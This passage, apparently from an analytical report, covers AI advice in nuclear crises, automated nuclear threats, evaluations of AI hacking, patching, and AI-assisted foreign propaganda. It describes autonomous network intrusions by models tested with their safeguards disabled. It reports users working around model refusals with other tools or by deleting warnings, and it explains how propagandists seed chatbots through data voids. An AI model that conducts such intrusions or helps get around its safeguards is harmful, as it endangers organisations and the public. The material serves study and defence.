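A model's advice matters only if people follow it. Automation bias makes people more likely to follow it, but they can also distrust machines too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from an AI system or a person.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Knowing a little may make people confident in AI before they have learned how it fails. The participants were members of the public doing a task with no real consequences, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained officer would accept a false warning of incoming missiles.

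The pattern suggests that the risk could be greatest soon after a military adopts a new system. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) similarly says that AI in nuclear command might be destabilising at first, but less so once people understand how to use it. Participants in the RAND workshops expected much the same of new tracking technology.

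Models can also give inconsistent advice. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and bring their president conflicting recommendations. If they compared answers, they might rightly trust the model less. If only one of them asked, nobody would know that the model might have answered differently on another run.

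None of these wargames tested how a human leader responds to a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. Researchers could give experienced officials the same crisis with no adviser, a cautious model or an aggressive one, and compare their decisions. Until someone does, the claim that models would push leaders toward nuclear war is an inference from two separate findings, that models sometimes recommend escalation and that people sometimes defer to machines.

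### Why a government might automate its threats

A government could also have a reason to let a machine make the final decision on whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens a nuclear attack on Britain if NATO comes to Estonia's defence. Carrying out the threat could bring nuclear retaliation against Russia, so British leaders may not believe it. They might believe it if a computer would launch the missiles automatically, because Russia's president could not then back down.

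The economist Thomas Schelling explained this commitment logic with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. But the first driver can't swerve to avoid a child on the road either. In the same way, an automated launch system makes a threat more believable by removing the person who might stop a mistaken attack, as a Soviet officer may have done during a false alarm in 1983.

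Mistakes can weaken the threat itself. Let p be the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes and a the chance of a mistaken attack if it stays out. D is the damage from a nuclear attack, and C is what NATO loses by abandoning Estonia. Intervening has an expected cost of pD, and staying out has an expected cost of aD + C. NATO does better by staying out if:

(p − a) × D > C

If NATO considers a nuclear attack 20 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, it should stay out when the probability of an attack if it intervenes (p) is more than five percentage points higher than the probability if it stays out (a). A machine that launches automatically when NATO intervenes raises p. But if the machine can also launch by mistake, it raises a, so NATO gains less by staying out.

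Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested automated nuclear threats in three experiments that used the same scenario, set in 2030. Participants first read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, President Putin decided whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

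The first experiment involved 800 members of the British public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation made the threat even more believable, raising the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 11 to 20 percent.

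The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of the British parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The public's answers support the claim about credibility better than the politicians' answers do.

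The participants' estimates of accidents make the result more puzzling. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by 12 points if NATO intervened and by 13 points if it did not, so the difference between p and a hardly changed. Among the politicians, the difference was about 11 points for the automated threat and 12 for the non-automated one. By the formula above, automation gave neither group a stronger reason to obey.

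Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations depend partly on such systems being new, so the effect might fade if automated threats became common.

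Explicit nuclear threats also made the British public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to either effect. A threat that succeeded in Estonia could therefore leave Russia facing better-armed opponents a few years later.

Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which may have made the threat more credible than a real one would be. In reality, Russia would have to prove that nobody could switch the system off. A secret off switch would let Russia's leaders stop a mistaken launch, and the threat would still work as long as NATO believed there was no switch. But NATO would have good reason to suspect one, since any sensible government would want it.

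## Tests of AI hacking ability

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its nuclear decisions, because they can give it a real program or a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. Models improved so quickly in 2026 that some tests became too easy within months. It is harder to judge what success in a test means for a hospital or power company whose staff are trying to keep intruders out.

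### Isolated challenges and comparisons with people

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has challenges at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

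Newer models get nearly perfect scores on some of these tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, averaged 100 percent both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems, but scored only 52 percent on avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51 percent.

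A short challenge also leaves out much of the work of a real attack. It usually tests one skill, and the model can assume a solution exists. A real attacker may have to combine dozens of steps, or spend days on a program that has no usable flaw.

Another approach is to measure tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, about a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than a threefold increase per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the tasks cover a narrow range of skills.

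Direct contests between models and people are less common. In a 2025 industrial-security competition, an AI agent called CAI led the human teams after seven hours. Its operators paused it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth, with 32 of 34 challenges solved. Alias Robotics, the company that made CAI, reported these results. Today's models are much stronger.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must work through machine by machine. The Last Ones, an AISI range, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI deliberately included a vulnerable route through each range.

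In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports better results from a later test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted attack route.

| Range | Planted route | Successful attempts |
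|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The two Astra models solved it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

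Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five hours went into passing the test and the five months into building it, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse many hacking requests. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

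The lack of a security team in the test could matter a great deal. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and at each one the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder and ending the attack. Even a model that never failed at a step would complete the attack only 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). That might be enough for a ransomware gang, which can try another company, but not for a spy who needs access to one particular network.

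The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI considers its results a lower bound, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models help human attackers.

### Searches for flaws in real software

To attack well-protected software, a hacker usually needs a flaw and an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Most tests measure exploit writing, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works. ExploitBench, for example, gives models descriptions of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program that runs code from web pages. It scores the models on how much control they gain.

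OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on this test. But a model may have seen published solutions during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent V8 flaws. While working on these, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, it also turned previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working exploits.

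OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can write working exploits for zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards and limited the most advanced abilities to approved users. It also rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" in its system card of 17 November.

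Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

No one has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so researchers can count the flaws a model finds but not the ones it misses. They therefore cannot tell how close AI is to finding most of a program's flaws. Beyond that point, better search tools should start to favour defenders.

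### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for them to use it.

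Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its figures.

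In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

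Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Compared with their 2025 level, 21 organisations published 142 percent more serious flaws in April and 262 percent more in May. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its developers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

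Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could write an exploit to check that a flaw was real. This ability makes the model dangerous, but it also saves defenders time and helps them decide what to fix first.

### Repairing what AI finds

Software flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 (6 percent). *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives later totals of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and 629 confirmed fixes (12 percent).

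VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports worse results, with only 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed. It also says that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning tool. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the analysis by VulnCheck, which sells security services, with Anthropic's figures and thought the criticism only partly justified. Outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, neither count includes it.

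Large organisations can repair software faster. In November 2026 the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

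### The interval between a fix and its installation

A published fix protects only the machines that have it installed. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then write an exploit and use it against customers who haven't yet installed the fix. AI reduces the time needed to write the exploit, the task where Epoch AI found the clearest advance.

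Suppose that in one country, half of the machines still lacking a fix receive it every 10 days, and in another, half receive it every 30 days. If h is this number of days and attackers need a days to produce an exploit, each machine is exposed to the exploit for an average of

(h / ln 2) × 0.5^(a/h) days

| | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Faster country: machines still without the fix | 12.5% | 93% |
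| Faster country: average exposure | 1.8 days | 13.5 days |
| Slower country: machines still without the fix | 50% | 98% |
| Slower country: average exposure | 21.6 days | 42.3 days |

Faster exploit writing hurts both countries. The country that installs fixes faster loses most of its earlier protection, but the slower country's exposure rises more, by about 21 days per machine compared with 12. If each day of exposure does the same damage, the slower country suffers more of the added damage. The faster country could also cut its average exposure to 0.7 days by fixing half of its remaining vulnerable machines each day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

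Many organisations cannot move that quickly. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP, released in 2001, because other software on the machine depends on it. Organisations may also need to test an update and get it approved. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds old weaknesses. The problem is likely to be worse in countries with older equipment and fewer technicians, which had no part in deciding to build these models.

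When a Glasswing partner repairs a common program, a hospital in a country with no access to Mythos can also benefit by installing the fix. A hospital that does not install it is in more danger than before, because attackers can learn from the fix where the weakness is. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of them exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

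People who find software flaws usually give the software's maker time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. A long wait is riskier when attackers with similar models may find the same flaw. But if a volunteer maintainer cannot write a fix in 30 days, publication could reveal to attackers a flaw that has no fix.

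Restricting a model gives defenders only a limited head start, because developers of open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November roughly matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. So about seven months after Glasswing began, an open-weight model had broadly similar abilities on such tests. By then, open-source projects had confirmed fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic counted.

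## Reports of AI use in foreign propaganda

Evidence about who uses AI in real propaganda campaigns, and whether anyone reads what they produce, comes mostly from academics who study the campaigns from outside and from AI companies that catch their own users taking part. Persuasion experiments cannot answer either question. The evidence points to a clear rise in output, but the signs of larger audiences are much weaker.

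### DC Weekly before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University revealed that DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation. Researchers had already saved a nearly complete copy of the site, including articles from before and after it adopted AI on about 20 September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two periods using 22,889 of these articles.

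Before the switch, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state outlet RT and an American site called The Gateway Pundit. Afterwards, its operators took stories from Fox News and Russian state media and had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite them. They accidentally revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes with the articles. According to one note, the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other notes contained scores for the importance of each source article, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose what to rewrite.

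Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared against the busier months before that, which makes the estimate more cautious. A measure of topic variety rose by about half. The operators had previously needed articles that already had the right slant, but with AI they could add the slant to mainstream stories. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive than the old ones.

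Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else in the same month. The rewritten articles also served mostly to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that readers would believe the dozen or so invented stories it existed to spread. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. AI therefore gave the operators more filler, but the study cannot show whether it helped them deceive more people. AI may have made the site easier to replace, since several similar sites appeared within months of the BBC's report.

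### The work propagandists give to AI

More recent evidence comes from the companies whose models propagandists use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four from the preceding months.

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform. A category 3 campaign has spread through several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

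| Operator and audience | Main uses of AI | Size | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operative, Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, forged official documents, staff management | Daily radio broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency, six continents | Writing and rewriting news | About 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 articles | 2 | Anthropic |
| Turkish technology company, Malaysia | Profiling voters, running fake accounts | About 1,000 accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
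| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies, Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, invented personas, translation | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 | Anthropic |
| People linked to the UAE government, UN and European officials | Testimony, reports, files on critics | About 300 accounts | 3 | Anthropic |
| Iranian opposition in exile, Iranians | Impersonating an activist, profiling contacts | Data from over 500 channels | 2 | Anthropic |
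| Supporters of an alleged Russian cult leader, Argentina | Short articles, comments, translation | Six Facebook pages | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian operator, sub-Saharan Africa | Long articles, social media posts | 53 articles under one invented name | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Russian "Rybar" network, several countries | Comments, translation, sales pitches | Main channel with 1.4 million subscribers | High 3 | OpenAI |

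The table leaves out two domestic campaigns, in Kenya and Bangladesh, and two unrated foreign campaigns, which involved Russian state media and Chinese law enforcement.

Much of this work was administrative. The Russian operative in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation also scored the radio staff's articles against criteria Claude had written, then asked Claude to recommend whom to fire. The Iranian users had it draft manuals and plans that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. Governments that already have propaganda departments may benefit more from this kind of help than from slightly better articles.

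AI also helps small companies sell propaganda to anyone who pays. The French agency's sites supported different political sides in different countries, sometimes by rewriting the same story to favour opposing sides. The agency published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to the Congolese government. Anthropic traced the sites to the agency through their shared hosting, but could not establish who had paid for the articles. Propaganda's sponsors have long hired contractors to make attribution harder, and a contractor that uses AI needs fewer employees, which leaves fewer people who might leak information about the work.

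The Iranian exiles' operation most resembled the conversations that worked so well in persuasion experiments. They gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so that it could copy his style, then used it to chat with his contacts, who apparently did not know that Claude was writing the messages. Nobody has measured how many of them changed their minds. But the same network was sorting people inside Iran by city, political views and arrest history, so even contacts it failed to persuade may have given it sensitive information.

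The models' refusals sometimes slowed these users down without stopping them. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools.

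### Why some posts travelled and others did not

The campaign against Takaichi drew little attention. None of the videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The person reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so some posts may have disappeared before anyone could count their views.

The Rybar network used one ChatGPT prompt to produce seven tweets, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, and the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Since ChatGPT wrote both tweets in response to the same prompt, the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

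The campaigns with the highest ratings also reached people through outlets that already had an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017, years before its staff could use Claude. In other cases, operators got their articles onto real news sites in Africa and Argentina. Many of the African articles carried the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. AI could make a larger difference on news sites than on social media, because a short-staffed site may accept fluent, free articles from a stranger, and AI can supply as many as the site will publish.

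Anthropic found that people working for Sputnik and RT, Russian state broadcasters with large audiences, used Claude to turn Russian material into articles, captions and voiceover scripts, some of which went on air. One editor had Claude write up claims it had flagged as unverified, then told it to remove the warnings. A Telegram post that exactly matched one of the resulting texts had only about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell how much of the broadcasters' total output was produced with Claude.

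### The 2026 American midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a new account on X posted two videos in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the man whose name was used told Lead Stories that he was not the person in the video (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

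NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the accusation spread. Fifteen accounts that looked like bots shared it at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and smaller accounts pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. X then suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two deleted their posts.

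Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for filming actors and using AI to swap their faces. In 2024, it had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. The method relies on actors and influencers as well as AI, and some of the influencers may take money.

By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* credits this finding to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. The article argues that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a stranger's post. That is plausible, but nobody has published how many people saw such an answer. Also, a person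 who asked whether Talarico had faced the accusation had probably heard it already.

American campaigners also made fakes of Talarico. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated advertisement in March in which he seemed to speak to the camera. If Texans came to distrust videos of him, Russia would be only one possible cause.

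On 21 October, two Democratic members of Congress, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, described to reporters a classified intelligence assessment of foreign efforts to influence voters before the midterms. They said Russia was spreading claims of every kind to create a sense of chaos, and opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese efforts were more targeted. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Iran and North Korea were also trying to influence voters. Himes and Warner gave little detail about those two countries, and did not say how much any of the four relied on AI.

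They did say no country seemed to be trying to tamper with votes. American officials use the word "interference" only for such tampering and call propaganda "influence", while Canada and Australia count covert propaganda as interference.

All these accounts date from before the vote on 3 November, and official assessments made afterwards can take a long time to become public. Intelligence agencies finished their classified review of the 2024 election in 2025, but *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) did not report its conclusions until September 2026, and then from anonymous sources. At that pace, the findings on the 2026 midterms would come out shortly before the 2028 presidential election. The review of the 2024 election found no successful interference. If the agencies used "interference" in its American sense, the finding leaves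 open whether propaganda changed anyone's vote.

The public may also get less help from the government than before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* says the Trump administration has scaled back its work against foreign disinformation. Universities and private companies did most of the public tracing of the Talarico videos.

### Seeding chatbots with propaganda

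A propagandist can get a claim into a chatbot's answers by publishing it on so many web pages that AI companies collect it with the rest of their training data, or by having it online when the chatbot searches the web for an answer. The Talarico accusation almost certainly got in through a web search, since companies do not retrain their models overnight.

Researchers call deliberate attempts of this kind "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots run on. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. Lawfare reported that the network had about 150 sites, published tens of thousands of articles a week, and aimed more to dominate search results and influence AI models than to reach human readers. Decode39 later reported nearly 300 sites.

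In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claims and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, though about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports.

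Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones that could get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that identified the claims as disinformation. Their own results depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
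| Detailed claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

They concluded that the chatbots were encountering data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If Pravda's huge output had shaped the models in general, its sites should have appeared in answers to all three types of question.

This is good evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots say about well-covered events, but weaker evidence against seeding as a tactic, because propagandists can create data voids by inventing stories. If someone invents a story about a secret laboratory in Armenia, no newspaper will have written about it, so a chatbot will find only the propagandist's pages. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids deliberately. Storm-1516 created one when it posted the Talarico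 videos, whether or not it intended to influence chatbots, and the void lasted until journalists had checked the story.

The test was also small, ran in English on a single day in April 2025, and used models that the companies have since replaced. A January 2026 audit listed among NewsGuard's *Reports* found that 11 AI tools still repeated false claims on controversial subjects more than 28 percent of the time. Not all of those claims were Russian, and NewsGuard picks claims it already knows are circulating, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably far lower.

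If chatbots repeat propaganda mainly because few reliable sources cover some subjects, AI companies can address the problem without identifying the propagandists. Their chatbots could warn users when an answer relies on one or two obscure pages, as some search engines do. News organisations could also publish on neglected subjects, but they cannot anticipate every false claim.

### From posts to changed opinions

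The best-known Russian campaign predates generative AI. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg used fake American accounts to support Donald Trump's election campaign and stir up division. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at the operation's peak, and that the material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users.

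For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

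The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. They studied only Twitter, and a survey of this size could miss an effect large enough to matter in a close election.

A calculation shows how small such effects can be. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a campaign reaches 1 percent of them, or 100,000 people. If it changes the opinions of 3 percent of those people, or 3,000, and a third of the changes last until the vote, the campaign has changed the opinions of 1,000 people, or one voter in 10,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

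| Assumption | Lower value | Opinions changed | Higher value | Opinions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of voters | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Share reached | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Share of those reached who change their minds | 1% | 333 | 10% | 3,333 |
| Share of changes that last | One tenth | 300 | All | 3,000 |

With 10 million voters, the lower values of the other three assumptions give ten changed opinions, and the higher values give 100,000. The original 1,000 would make no difference in most elections but could decide an exceptionally close one. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

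Reach is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. In the Rybar batch, the most popular tweet had over 2,600 times as many views as the least popular one, whereas the effects in persuasion experiments usually differ by a factor of a few. Views also overstate the number of people reached, because some come from abroad, some from repeat viewers and some from machines. The platform that the Turkish company built for Malaysia had a setting for the total number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. If a tenth of the Talarico video's 857,000 first-day views came from separate Texas voters, it reached less than half a percent of the state's more than 18 million registered voters that day.

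The people a campaign reaches may also agree with it already. If nine out of ten do, the 1,000 changed opinions become 100.

But propagandists may not be trying to change opinions. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that persuading anybody is hard but reinforcing existing beliefs is possible. Lisa Kaplan, who founded a company that tracks such campaigns, thinks the last posts before an election aim to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid. The calculation does not count supporters who decide to vote or opponents who stay at home.

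AI mainly makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Posting twice as many articles to the same few followers hardly changes the share of voters reached. That share would rise if AI helped operators build convincing accounts that gained real followers, place articles in real newspapers or get claims into chatbots' answers. Of these three, the companies' reports include examples of newspaper placement, but no readership figures for the articles.

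### Campaigns and effects that company reports miss

Company reports describe only the campaigns that the companies caught, and Anthropic says that it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It often sees a campaign while the operator is preparing it, but not after the material goes online. Banning an account during preparation makes the campaign more likely to fail, so the low ratings partly reflect the company's own intervention. Operators who make fewer mistakes are less likely to appear in such reports, and they may also be better at finding an audience.

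Models that people run on their own computers are a larger gap. OpenAI learned of the Chinese operation because one person used ChatGPT to edit progress reports. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the local use of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the posts that OpenAI found online seemed to come from its models. OpenAI would have seen none of this activity if the person had edited the reports with Qwen instead of ChatGPT.

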